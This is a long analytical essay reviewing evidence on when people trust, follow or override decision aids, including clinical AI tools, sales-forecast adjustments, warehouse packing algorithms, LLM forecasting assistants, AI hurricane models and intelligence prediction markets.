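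Doctors also choose tools for particular jobs. Rodman told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general-purpose model. His using each tool for one task is weak evidence of how well it would do the other. AI use in general is now too common to be good evidence about any one product. EMARKETER cites a survey by Doximity, a rival of OpenEvidence, in which 74% of physicians used AI daily.

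Nadler told Palmer that doctors start by asking OpenEvidence questions they can already answer, use the replies to decide how far to trust it, and then move on to questions they can't. This is a sensible check, but it covers only the topics where the doctor needs the least help. A tool could answer all of these questions correctly and still be wrong about rare diseases that the doctor knows little about.

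OpenEvidence's citations are also only partly reassuring. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,979 references and confirmed none as fabricated, but did not test whether they supported the answers. In July 2026 the company began showing a grade for the strength of the evidence behind each answer. The grade could work like an informative confidence score if answers with better grades are right more often.

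Nadler has proposed filling the gap in evidence on patients' health by comparing readmissions, errors and deaths between health systems that happened to adopt different tools. Ethan Goh, one of the NOHARM researchers, told Palmer that such a study would be possible but would have to account for many other differences between the systems. Hospitals could reduce that problem by introducing a tool to their clinics in random order, as the Saudi hospitals did with their sepsis alert.

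### What clinicians say about trust

Surveys are a cheaper source of evidence, and researchers published several in 2026. *Artificial intelligence in primary care* (Chan, Kirubaharan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 studies and concluded that adoption depends less on what the technology can do than on trust, workflow and relationships with patients. But most of the studies collected opinions, and the review did not assess the studies' quality. It shows that clinicians name trust as a reason for using or avoiding AI, but not that raising their trust would change what they do.

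The answers also depend on what "trust" refers to. In *Is accuracy enough?*, Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues (2026) surveyed 64 staff and 129 patients at Norwegian clinics that test nerve and brain function. Of the staff, 78% trusted public health services to handle patients' data properly when training AI, and only 8% trusted commercial suppliers to do so. These figures measure trust in data protection, and a doctor who distrusts commercial suppliers with data could still follow every recommendation their systems make. The survey's question about trusting an AI system's decision concerned a hypothetical system that was as accurate as a physician. Only 11% of the invited patients replied, and the response rate among staff is unknown.

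Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, asked 57 intensive care and emergency clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta when they would trust an AI recommendation. For stable patients, 75% would, compared with 44% for critically ill patients and for emergency patients without a diagnosis. Ten of the 11 clinicians interviewed preferred a mock alert that let them opt in to a recommended change over one that made them opt out. Opt-in alerts could reduce adherence, since people often keep the default.

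The survey took place in early 2025, a few months after Emory's hospitals had introduced Epic's second sepsis model. Records of how staff responded to the model's alerts would have been a useful check on their answers. At the hospitals with TREWS, Henry and colleagues found that emergency department staff and clinicians who had dealt with an alert before were more likely than others to respond. Emory's clinicians reported some of their lowest trust for emergency patients without a diagnosis. Both findings can be true, because the hospitals and questions differed, but a manager who had only the survey might have kept the alerts out of the emergency department, where staff at other hospitals were more likely to respond to them.

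## Forecasting tools in companies, weather services and forecasting tournaments

Forecasting gives a sharper test than medicine of whether people are right to ignore an aid, because a hospital may never learn whether a patient would have recovered without an alert. A company that forecasts next month's sales finds out the actual figure next month. If it has kept both the software's forecast and the one its staff finally used, it can work out whether each override helped. Forecasting can also show whether people come to trust a more accurate aid once they have seen its record.

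### Adjusted sales forecasts

Many companies use software that predicts sales of each product from past sales. Planners then adjust the prediction for things the software doesn't know about, such as a coming promotion. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies to see whether these adjustments improve accuracy. Three of the companies manufactured medicines, food and cleaning products respectively, and the fourth was a national retailer. On average, adjustments made the manufacturers' forecasts more accurate and the retailer's less accurate.

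*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, breaks the errors down by the direction of the adjustment. The figures below are percentages of actual sales, and the means leave out the most extreme values.

| Forecasts | Median error, software | Median error, adjusted | Mean error, software | Mean error, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
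| Manufacturers, raised | 20.2% | 17.6% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 20.7% | 15.7% | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Retailer, raised | 21.2% | 43.2% | 32.1% | 64.9% |
| Retailer, lowered | 25.0% | 20.9% | 40.9% | 28.5% |

Lowering a forecast usually helped, but raising one was much riskier. At the manufacturers, raising forecasts slightly reduced the typical error but increased the mean error, because some of the increases were far too large. About a third of their upward adjustments were in the wrong direction, with sales coming in below the software's original forecast. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) attribute these mistakes to optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. They also found that small adjustments were mostly a waste of time. Larger ones helped more, probably because planners risked them only when they had solid information.

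Overall, adjustments cut the manufacturers' mean error by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin write that banning upward adjustments would have raised that reduction to more than 20 points, but their figure seems to cover only the forecasts that planners lowered. Based on the working paper's numbers, the reduction across all adjusted forecasts would have been about 9 points, still more than twice what the planners achieved.

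The retailer's results look worse than they were. Its planners often estimated a level that sales would rarely exceed, rather than the most likely level, so that shops would not run out of stock, and they called this a forecast too. They also had reason to doubt their software, since repeating the previous week's sales would have been more accurate than its forecasts.

More recent data are less favourable to the planners. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. They found little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked; instead, planners seemed to respond to irrelevant cues.

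None of these studies compares two aids, so they can't show a less accurate aid producing better outcomes than a more accurate one. They show that rejecting advice has very different effects depending on which advice people reject. A company that made its planners follow the software every time would have lost the benefit of their downward adjustments.

### Software that expects to be overruled

The best field evidence for trading some quality for acceptance comes from the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. An algorithm there tells workers which box to use for an order and how to arrange the items to waste as little space as possible. Workers sometimes can't make everything fit, or don't want to spend time trying, so they fetch a larger box. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that workers departed from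 the instructions for 5.8% of packages. Some of these departures were improvements because the worker had information the algorithm lacked, but others only took extra time.

Sun and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicts which orders will cause trouble and recommends a larger box for them from the start. They randomly assigned orders to the old algorithm or the new one. Among the packages the new algorithm targeted, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

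The new recommendations are worse by the old algorithm's standard. Workers had packed about 70% of the targeted orders without switching to a larger box, and many of those orders now use more cardboard than necessary. Miller (2020) reports in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* that the time saved should be worth more than the extra material, and that Alibaba could save over $2.6 million a year. The experiment measured the reduction in packing time directly, but the financial savings are a projection.

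This resembles the milder advice in Elmalech's bidding game, but here the workers were doing their ordinary jobs. It is an inversion if the best advice means the tightest packing. If it means the cheapest packing once labour is included, the new algorithm was better and the old one had been optimising the wrong thing. Neither reading supports the claim about trust, because workers needed a box they could fill quickly and there is no sign that they thought better of the software afterwards.

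### A simple model that staff overruled

In a field experiment at Tapestry, the company that owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade, staff accepted a decision aid more readily when they could not see how it worked. People often assume the opposite, which might lead a company to choose a simple model over a more accurate but opaque one.

Tapestry's allocators decide how many of each product to send to each shop. They received recommendations from a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales for half of their decisions, and from a machine-learning model for the other half. The model used 16 weeks of sales, along with promotions and holidays, and the allocators couldn't follow its reasoning. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, found that when demand was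 very uncertain, allocators accepted the machine-learning model's recommendations more often than the weighted average's, and made better decisions with them.

Interviews with 14 employees suggested two reasons why allocators followed the opaque model more closely than the simple one. First, when the simple model recommended something odd, allocators made up a story about why it had gone wrong and overruled it, which DeStefano and colleagues call "overconfident troubleshooting". They couldn't do this with the opaque model. Second, they knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the opaque model. Brown reports in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* that overruling the simple model led to more empty shelves, fewer sales and lower revenue.

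Tapestry did not give up any accuracy, because the two models performed similarly in the comparison. The result therefore supports only the weak claim that acceptance can change outcomes when accuracy is about the same. It also can't separate the effect of opacity from the effect of colleagues' involvement, since the opaque model had both. A company could involve respected staff in developing any model, including its most accurate one.

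Kawaguchi, in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, found that workers in a vending-machine business were reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice about which drinks to stock, but became more willing once it used their own forecasts. Including their forecasts gave them a say in the result, as Dietvorst's adjustable models did for their users.

### When merchants' overrides pay

Two field experiments in car-parts retailing measured how overrides affect profit, with opposite results. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found that merchants who could override a tool's decisions reduced profitability by 5.77%. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025), merchants could change only the sales forecast that went into a stock-ordering algorithm,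 and profitability rose by 4.92% compared with leaving everything to the software.

Perhaps people should adjust an algorithm's inputs but not its outputs, because a merchant might know that a part is about to sell well without being good at calculating how many to order. However, these were separate experiments and may have differed in other ways.

In both experiments, merchants helped with products whose sales were still growing. In the first, their overrides raised profits on these products but lowered profits on mature and declining ones. In the second, merchants cut the average squared forecast error for growing products by more than half, from 5.98 to 2.35, but made almost no difference for established ones (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025, web appendix). People are most likely to know something extra about new products, which have little sales history for software to learn from.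 Yet merchants also changed the forecasts for about 80% of established products.

Almost all of the net gain in profit came from the most profitable 20% of products. Merchants seem to have taken more care over these, and their changes lost money on some less profitable products. Merchants' changes for products from large suppliers were especially profitable but did not significantly improve forecast accuracy, so better forecasts were not always the reason for higher profits.

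Both experiments compared software alone with software that people could change, so neither tested a less accurate aid that people accept more against a more accurate one. Because more adherence would have raised profits in the first experiment and lowered them in the second, a company shouldn't judge an aid by adherence alone.

Merchants may use their knowledge badly because they use it the same way every time. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises three experiments on predicting demand in which Balakrishnan and colleagues found this pattern. People tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's in the same proportions, whether or not they had information it lacked. As a result, they followed the algorithm too closely when their information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't. Telling them which facts the algorithm had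 already used reduced the problem without lowering accuracy.

### A forecasting assistant made worse on purpose

In forecasting tournaments, people estimate the probability of future events, such as inflation passing a certain level within a year. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, used questions like these to compare a good language-model assistant with one they had deliberately made worse. Nobody knew the answers yet, so neither the models nor the participants could look them up.

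In one study, 991 people recruited online each answered six forecasting questions and could consult an AI assistant as much as they liked. One group's assistant had instructions based on the habits of superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records in forecasting tournaments. It broke problems into parts and looked for errors in its own reasoning. Another group had the same kind of model with instructions to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events have happened). A control group had a weaker model that did not offer predictions.

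Schoenegger and colleagues expected the superforecasting assistant to help more than the noisy one. In the main analysis, the two assistants improved accuracy by similar amounts, between 24% and 28% compared with the control group. One of the six questions had an unusually large effect on this result. Without that question, the gain was 41% with the superforecasting assistant and 29% with the noisy one.

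The main analysis gives no reliable reason to prefer either assistant, and leaving out the unusual question favours the better one, so this is not an inversion. But that second analysis was exploratory, and a gap that depends so heavily on one question in six could easily change with a different set. The control group also had a chatbot, so the gains don't show how much either assistant helped compared with no AI.

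It isn't clear how much worse the noisy assistant's advice was. Instructions may change a model's forecasts less than one would expect. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested many prompts meant to improve accuracy, and most made little difference. One written by a superforecaster appeared to make forecasts worse. An instruction to be overconfident might have a stronger effect, but people can ignore an extreme forecast and still use the facts and arguments that come with it. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that the experiment with the noisy assistant does not isolate what caused the improvement.

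Language models have become much better at forecasting since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, when it could not reliably beat a forecaster who answered 50% to everything. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters on ForecastBench, a standard set of forecasting questions. The system was less accurate than the consensus in busy prediction markets, where people bet on events, but its forecasts added information that the market price lacked.

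A less accurate forecaster whose errors overlap less with the group's can be more useful to add than a more accurate one. The survey describes the same effect among language models, where a weaker model that makes different mistakes can add more than a stronger one whose answers duplicate the others'. This effect doesn't depend on trust, because a formula can combine the forecasts.

There is little evidence on how well people forecast with these stronger models. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), 78 students and other adults worked in teams of three. Twelve teams had no AI and 14 had one of four language models. The paper concludes that the people mattered, rather than the models' benchmark scores. However, with 14 teams divided among four models, each model had only three or four teams, far too few to rule out a sizeable difference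 between models.

The study also sorted AI users into those who adopted the model's answer with little thought, those who used the model to check their own guesses, and those who reasoned back and forth with it. These styles were closely tied to the participants' abilities, so the study can't show whether teaching someone a better style would improve their forecasts.

### Hurricane forecasters and AI

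Weather services have scored forecasts for decades. Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center predicts each storm's position and wind speed up to five days ahead. After each season, it publishes the errors in its own forecasts and in those of the models its forecasters consult. The forecasters usually blend several models, and some of their blending methods give more weight to models with better records.

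Until recently, most of these models simulated the physics of the atmosphere. AI models learn from decades of past weather instead. The early ones predicted storms' tracks well but underestimated the strongest winds, partly because their training data were too coarse to show the core of a hurricane. Google DeepMind trained a newer model on both past weather and records of nearly 5,000 cyclones. In the company's own tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's five-day track forecasts were on average 140 km closer to the storms' actual positions than those of the leading European physics model. It also had smaller errors in intensity than a specialised American hurricane model.

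In June 2025 Google began sharing live forecasts with the Hurricane Center. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, calculated preliminary errors for that year's Atlantic season, which had 13 named storms. Five days ahead, the Google model's average track error was 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main American physics model, the GFS. The Google model's track forecasts were also more accurate than the Hurricane Center's official ones.

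Forecasters were already using the model during the season. As Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica in October 2025, the forecaster Philippe Papin noted in a public bulletin that about 40 of the model's 50 scenarios showed the storm reaching category 5, the highest category. He wrote that he was not yet ready to forecast that because the track was still uncertain, but he called it a possibility. Melissa later struck Jamaica as a category 5 hurricane.

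Papin's response was close to what Lee and See mean by good resolution. He took the model seriously enough to warn of the danger, but he didn't fully follow it on a point where AI models had a weaker record. In this case he would have been more accurate if he had followed it fully.

Tests on past storms, direct contact with the developers and success in the first storms of the season could each have persuaded the forecasters to adopt the model. Its workings are far harder to follow than those of a physics simulation, so an explanation of how it reached its forecasts was not what persuaded them. Its adoption therefore counts against the idea that experts will accept only an aid they understand.

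A tool's strong record on one measure doesn't show that forecasters should rely on it for another. In December 2025 the US weather agency, NOAA, began running its own AI version of the GFS, in time for the 2026 hurricane season. It was better than the physics version at predicting hurricanes' tracks several days ahead, but its first release was worse at predicting their intensity. A single overall score would have hidden this difference. Forecasters can use the AI version for tracks and look elsewhere for wind speeds.

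### Can a good record earn trust?

If people reject the more accurate of two aids only because they distrust it, publishing both aids' errors should eventually change their minds. The less accurate aid's advantage would then be temporary. Besides the hurricane forecasters, some evidence for this comes from Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, where a tool recommends prices for clearance sales. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied how closely managers followed the tool. According to IESE Insight, showing managers the revenue they had achieved, in an easily interpreted form, led those who had overridden the tool most to follow it more.

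Scores don't always have this effect. Fildes and colleagues cite an experiment by Lim and O'Connor (1995) in which people kept adjusting forecasts even though a display showed them that the adjustments were reducing accuracy and costing them money. At the manufacturers, 43% of the upward adjustments that followed a wrong-direction adjustment were also in the wrong direction. *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2021) describes another supply-chain company where people kept using the software poorly.

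The Hurricane Center routinely scores its forecasts, while the companies had the data but made little use of them. None of the companies Fildes and Goodwin observed kept effective records of why planners made each adjustment, so planners couldn't find out which of their reasons were good. Planners may also want something other than accuracy. For example, a manager who fears being blamed for empty shelves has a reason to keep forecasting too high, even if past forecasts proved too high.

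Scoring also takes more cases to show which aid is better when their accuracy is similar. Suppose that two aids make yes-or-no predictions, are right 90% and 80% of the time, and make independent errors. After about 100 cases, the better aid's expected lead is twice its standard error, which is roughly the point where luck is no longer a good explanation. If the aids are right 82% and 80% of the time, this takes about 3,100 cases. Forecasts for the same hurricane tend to share errors, so a season with 13 storms provides less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. Such a season can reveal a gap as wide as the one between Google's model and the GFS, but not a small one.

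Even perfect scoring would remove only the cases where a less accurate aid produces better outcomes because people distrust the more accurate one. Li and Steyvers's participants saw the right answer after every trial, and the least accurate aid still did better than most of the others. Showing Alibaba's packers how little space the original algorithm wasted would not have made them faster either, because they still had to fit everything into the box.

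## Intelligence analysis: accurate forecasts that went unused

From 2010 to 2020, US intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on a classified network. Its forecasts were scored, but analysts hardly ever cited them, whereas hurricane forecasters adopted Google's AI model within a season of seeing how well it did. People in a prediction market buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as the crowd's estimate of the event's probability. For example, a price of 60 cents for a share that pays a dollar if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date implies a chance of about 60%. The agencies' market used points instead of money.

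Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* that about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts on the prediction market. Yet one official they interviewed estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the results. This would be a case of people choosing a trusted source over a more accurate one only if the market was more accurate than the reports and people ignored it because they distrusted it.

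### Comparing the market with analysts' reports

The main evidence on accuracy comes from *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018). Intelligence reports usually express forecasts in words, such as "we cannot rule out", so the researchers first had to turn those words into numbers.

The researchers started with 41 reports from 2012 to 2014, each giving the consensus of several analysts from different agencies. They wrote questions based on the forecasts in these reports. In their fictional example, a passage warning that one group might confront another's militia became a question about whether fighting between the two would kill at least 100 people in a week before a set date. Reviewers at the organisation that had produced each report checked the wording. Of the final 99 questions, 71 were precise like this one and 28 kept the reports'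 vaguer language.

The market's administrators posted the questions for its users to bet on. Separately, five experienced analysts who had not written the reports gave four probabilities for each question they took on: their own forecast before reading the report, the probability they thought the report implied, that estimate adjusted for events since publication, and their own forecast again. Most questions had only two or three readers. Stastny and Lehner compared each reader's estimate with the market's forecast on the same day.

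The table shows two measures of error. The average gap is the average distance between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score squares each gap before averaging. Lower is better on both. The Brier scores come from Mandel's commentary *Too soon to tell* (2019).

| Forecast | Average gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.302 | 0.188 |
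| Reports, as readers interpreted them | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| Reports, adjusted for later events | 0.394 | 0.238 |
| Readers' own forecasts, before reading | 0.371 | 0.194 |
| Readers' own forecasts, after reading | – | 0.150 |

The market's forecasts were about 11 percentage points closer to the truth than the reports'. The market's users had newer information, because the reports were 13 to 237 days old when the questions were posted, but adjusting the reports for later events closed little of the gap. The market's lead was also largest on the questions posted soonest. It was 0.170 for delays of up to 35 days and 0.017 for delays of more than 50. If newer information explained the lead, the lead should have grown with the delay. But the questions with long delays may have differed in other ways.

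Neither set of forecasts was very good. The published figures imply that 18 of the 99 events happened, and both the market and the reports put the chances too high. Answering 18% to every question would have given an average gap of about 0.30, the same as the market's, although nobody could have known that rate in advance. The market was better at identifying the most likely events. All six events that it put above 80% happened, compared with three of the five that the reports put above 80%.

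### Mandel's objections

Mandel, a researcher at Canada's defence research agency, doubts that the readers' estimates represent what the reports said. The readers had just written down their own forecasts on the same scale, and he thinks it implausible that they could set those forecasts aside when interpreting the reports. The readers' forecasts and interpretations correlated at 0.52. Stastny and Lehner had checked how often a reader's own forecast and interpretation fell on the same side of the average interpretation. This happened 61% of the time, against 50% by chance, and they concluded that the readers' forecasts had only a small influence on their interpretations.

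The readers also disagreed with each other, and their interpretations differed by at least 50 percentage points on 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader. Some of this disagreement was due to unclear reports, which a policymaker would also have had trouble interpreting.

Mandel's most damaging finding is that the five readers' own forecasts, which each made alone before seeing the report, had almost the same Brier score as the market. The market's lead over the reports may therefore come from the difficulty of turning prose into numbers. The market still did better than these readers on the average gap between forecast and outcome, but that measure rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance can expect a smaller gap by answering 0%. The Brier score is the better guide here because it rewards forecasters for giving the probability they believe.

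Mandel also reports that the readers scored 0.150 after reading the reports, slightly better than the market. The standard deviation of 0.355 is almost the largest possible for scores with that average, and would mean that nearly every forecast was close to 0% or 100%. That seems unlikely, so the calculation may contain an error.

His other objections concern who was forecasting and when. The market's users volunteered, chose their questions, updated their forecasts when they liked and learned how accurate they had been. The people who wrote the reports generally worked on assigned topics to a deadline. These differences don't matter to a policymaker who only wants the more accurate forecast, but they do matter to an agency that is thinking of making all its analysts take part, because the market may have been accurate because it attracted people who were already good at forecasting.

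Mandel proposes giving the same questions to the market and to analysts who answer them in their usual way. He concludes that without such a test, the study neither confirms nor rules out a benefit from the market. Other evidence suggests that crowds can forecast well. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) reports that the Good Judgment Project, a team that recruited members of the public for a government forecasting tournament, beat the classified market by 25% to 30%. That result compares two crowds, so it doesn't show how either would have done against the reports.

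### Was distrust the reason?

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about the market or the tournament, and sorted their answers into five kinds of obstacle. Most interviewees raised more than one. The last column shows whether each obstacle amounts to distrust of the forecasts.

| Obstacle | Share who raised it | Typical complaint | Is it distrust? |
|---|---|---|---|
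| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | No office had the job of getting the forecasts used | No |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Probabilities did not help with decisions | Mostly not |
| Perceived efficacy | 48% | Analysts did not know the market's record, or doubted its numbers | Partly |
| Ease of use | 8% | Analysts had no time to try it | No |
| Lack of transparency | 8% | The method was hard to follow | Yes |

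The market's institutional history supports the first explanation. The National Intelligence Council, which works across the US intelligence agencies, took responsibility for the market and then handed it back to IARPA, the research agency that had helped launch it. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was not part of their job, and the funding ran out in 2020. Even an analyst who thought highly of the forecasts would have had little professional reason to cite them.

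One interviewee suspected that middle managers feared a system that would record where they had been wrong. That fear is almost the opposite of distrust, since a person who fears being scored may expect the scores to be accurate.

The third obstacle combines ignorance with doubt. One analyst said, "I truly did not know it was valuable at all", and had assumed that the market was for bored colleagues without a real job. Unlike people in experiments on algorithm aversion, he hadn't formed his low opinion of the market by watching it make mistakes, so telling him about its record might have been enough to change his mind. Another interviewee said that most policymakers found such percentages too "squishy" to act on, which is closer to distrust.

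These percentages are only a rough guide to what went wrong. They come mainly from answers to a question about how to make future forecasting projects permanent, and an answer counted towards an obstacle if any of the three researchers thought it was related. The researchers found most interviewees through forecasting projects and academic contacts, so analysts who distrusted the market enough to avoid it were less likely to be interviewed. Distrust may therefore have been more common among analysts than it was among the interviewees.

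### Cosmic Bazaar and INFER

The British government started its own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. Users entered probabilities directly instead of trading shares, and a leaderboard ranked users by accuracy. By April 2021 it had 1,300 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries. Ciocca and colleagues presented it as a possible model for the United States, largely because so many people took part. By 2023 it had 2,000 forecasters, according to its American counterpart, INFER (2023).

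INFER grew out of a project at Georgetown University and opened to the public in February 2022 with the National Intelligence Council's support. Its first questions covered technologies such as AI and quantum computing. In 2023 it agreed to compare forecasts with Cosmic Bazaar on identical questions. The research organisation RAND took it on in 2024 and relaunched it as the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RAND, 2024). In May 2025 RAND still aimed to make it the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025).

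Neither platform is still running. The Cabinet Office (2024) was looking for a supplier of crowd-forecasting software in August 2024, but Ingber reports in *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies* that Cosmic Bazaar has since ended. Its work may resume through the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank. The American platform is now a read-only archive. RAND records 3,433 forecasters and 200,901 forecasts for it, but gives no reason for the closure.

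Large numbers of forecasters are poor evidence that anyone used the forecasts. The classified market had more forecasters than either of these platforms, but almost no reports cited it. Neither Cosmic Bazaar nor the American platform appears to have published how often policymakers or report writers consulted its forecasts.

The American platform also shows that supplying reasons may not be enough to keep such a project going. Its users wrote 183,752 explanations, about nine for every ten forecasts, which largely answered the complaint that crowd forecasts come without reasoning. But policymakers would still have needed someone to sort through the explanations and take responsibility for them.

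### What a report offers besides a probability

Policymakers' lack of interest in probabilities seems to conflict with a finding by Ciocca and colleagues, apparently from the same interviews, that most interviewees preferred percentages to words. They had good reason, because "moderately likely" meant anything from 50% to 75% to most of them. The two findings are compatible if policymakers would rather have a number than a vague word but need more than a number to make a decision.

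One interviewee argued that most important foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Whether this is right depends on how the harm from acting compares with the harm from not acting. Suppose a government is deciding whether to evacuate an embassy before a possible coup, and evacuating would do a tenth as much harm as leaving staff to be caught in one. It should evacuate if the chance of a coup is above 10%, so 20% and 40% lead to the same decision. If evacuating would do three-tenths as much harm, the threshold is 30%, and the government should evacuate at 40% but not at 20%. A more accurate probability improves the decision only when it moves the estimate across the threshold.

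A written report can help in either case. If it explains that a coup depends on one general's loyalty, policymakers know what to watch for and whom they might try to influence. If it describes its sources, they can notice when two warnings rest on the same informant. They can also question the people who wrote it and hold them responsible. Martin's *ai and expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal, describes intelligence as work that decision-makers delegate because they cannot observe and interpret the world themselves. A market price gives them the result of that interpretation but no way to check it.

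Stastny and Lehner found some evidence that the reports' reasoning was useful even when their forecasts were not. When readers moved their own forecast towards the report's, they became more accurate in 72 cases and less accurate in 81. When they moved away from it, they became more accurate in 32 of 37 cases. For example, one reader started at 60%, thought the report implied 75%, and ended at 25%. Stastny and Lehner infer that readers had learned something from the analysis that the analysts who wrote it had missed.

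A simpler explanation is that lowering a forecast was usually right, because about 82% of the events never happened. A reader who lowered every forecast would have been right to do so about 82% of the time without learning anything from the reports, and the readers in these 37 cases were right 86% of the time. If most of their changes were downward, as in the example, the result is little evidence of the reports' value.

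Preferring a report to a bare probability is therefore reasonable, even when the probability is more accurate, though there is little evidence that reports lead to better judgments. Reasons can also mislead, as they did for the physicians who accepted wrong advice because its citations seemed to support it. This preference doesn't justify ignoring the market, because an analyst could include the market's forecast in the report and explain any disagreement. Samotin and colleagues found that 60% of their interviewees favoured requiring this, while others feared that it would become a formality. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) also presents forecasting as a supplement to established methods.

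### Language models for analysts

AI tools that search and summarise documents fit more easily into an analyst's work, because they help to write the report instead of competing with it. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, tested such a tool with 30 German soldiers, excluding one for technical reasons. The soldiers had half an hour to answer questions about the 2017 poison gas attack on Khan Shaykhun in Syria, using 50 news articles, about a third of which were irrelevant. One group had a language model that summarised articles and answered questions with references, plus software that highlighted names and places. The other had an ordinary keyword search.

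Soldiers with the AI tool scored 18.2 points on average, and those without it scored 11.5. Their probability judgments were also closer to those of experts, differing by 0.85 steps on a five-step scale instead of 1.04. They were no more confident in their sources than the other soldiers. Most of the benefit came on questions with short factual answers, such as how many people were injured. The tool made no significant difference on questions that required an argument.

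The tool also failed on two trick questions. One asked which other nations had joined the American air strike that followed the attack. The correct answer was none, but the tool tended to find some passage that seemed to fit. This kind of mistake is dangerous in intelligence work, where analysts often need to report an absence of evidence.

Nitzl and colleagues counted answers as correct if they matched those of seven military analysts, who worked without AI or a time limit and took almost four hours on average. The experiment shows that the tool helped students agree with experts under time pressure, but it can't show whether the students would have noticed something the experts had missed. It also didn't compare the tool with a second AI tool. One of the researchers works for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company.

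American agencies are adopting language models with far more support from senior leaders than the prediction market ever had. Several of Samotin's interviewees said that a forecasting platform needs a senior champion. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, says in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) that the agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach. The agency's OSIRIS system already summarises public information and answers analysts' questions, according to The Cipher Brief, and its deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects AI to become an everyday "co-worker" for analysts within a few years. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that the agencies could become obsolete without such changes.

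Methods for checking these tools are less developed. Ellis said that analysts are experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite what the models produce. They have yet to settle how much confidence to place in this output, or how to separate a model's synthesis from an analyst's own judgment. British researchers Hughes, Carter and colleagues argue in *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* that analysts who refuse to use AI risk missing important patterns, but that using it adds to the uncertainty already in their work.

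Checking the final draft may not be enough, because every sentence in a report could be accurate even if the analyst overlooked another explanation. If a model suggests the first few explanations for an event, the analyst may never look for evidence of a different one. Analysts who use the same model may also make the same mistake, so agreement between their reports would be weaker evidence than it appears. Agencies could limit both problems by having analysts write down their own hypotheses before using the model and record what it contributed.

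### Scoring warnings that change events

None of these studies measured what happened after a policymaker read a forecast or a report, partly because of secrecy and partly because a decision usually has many causes besides the intelligence behind it. The prediction market would count as a case of inversion only if policymakers made better decisions with the reports than they would have made with the market, and no public study appears to have tested this.

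Even an agency with full access to the records would have difficulty judging the accuracy of its warnings, because a warning about an attack may lead a government to prevent it. Weather services don't have this problem with hurricanes, since a forecast doesn't change a hurricane's path. Suppose that analysts correctly give each of 100 planned attacks a 60% chance of happening if nobody intervenes. If policymakers ignore the warnings, about 60 attacks happen and the forecasts get a Brier score of 0.24. If policymakers act on the warnings and cut the chance to 20%, only about 20 attacks happen, but the score worsens to 0.32, making the analysts look less accurate even though their warnings prevented about 40 attacks.

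This could have biased the comparison between the reports and the market. If a report led officials to prevent a crisis, its forecast would count as an error, while the market's users could see the officials' response and lower their estimates. Nobody knows whether this happened with any of the 99 questions.

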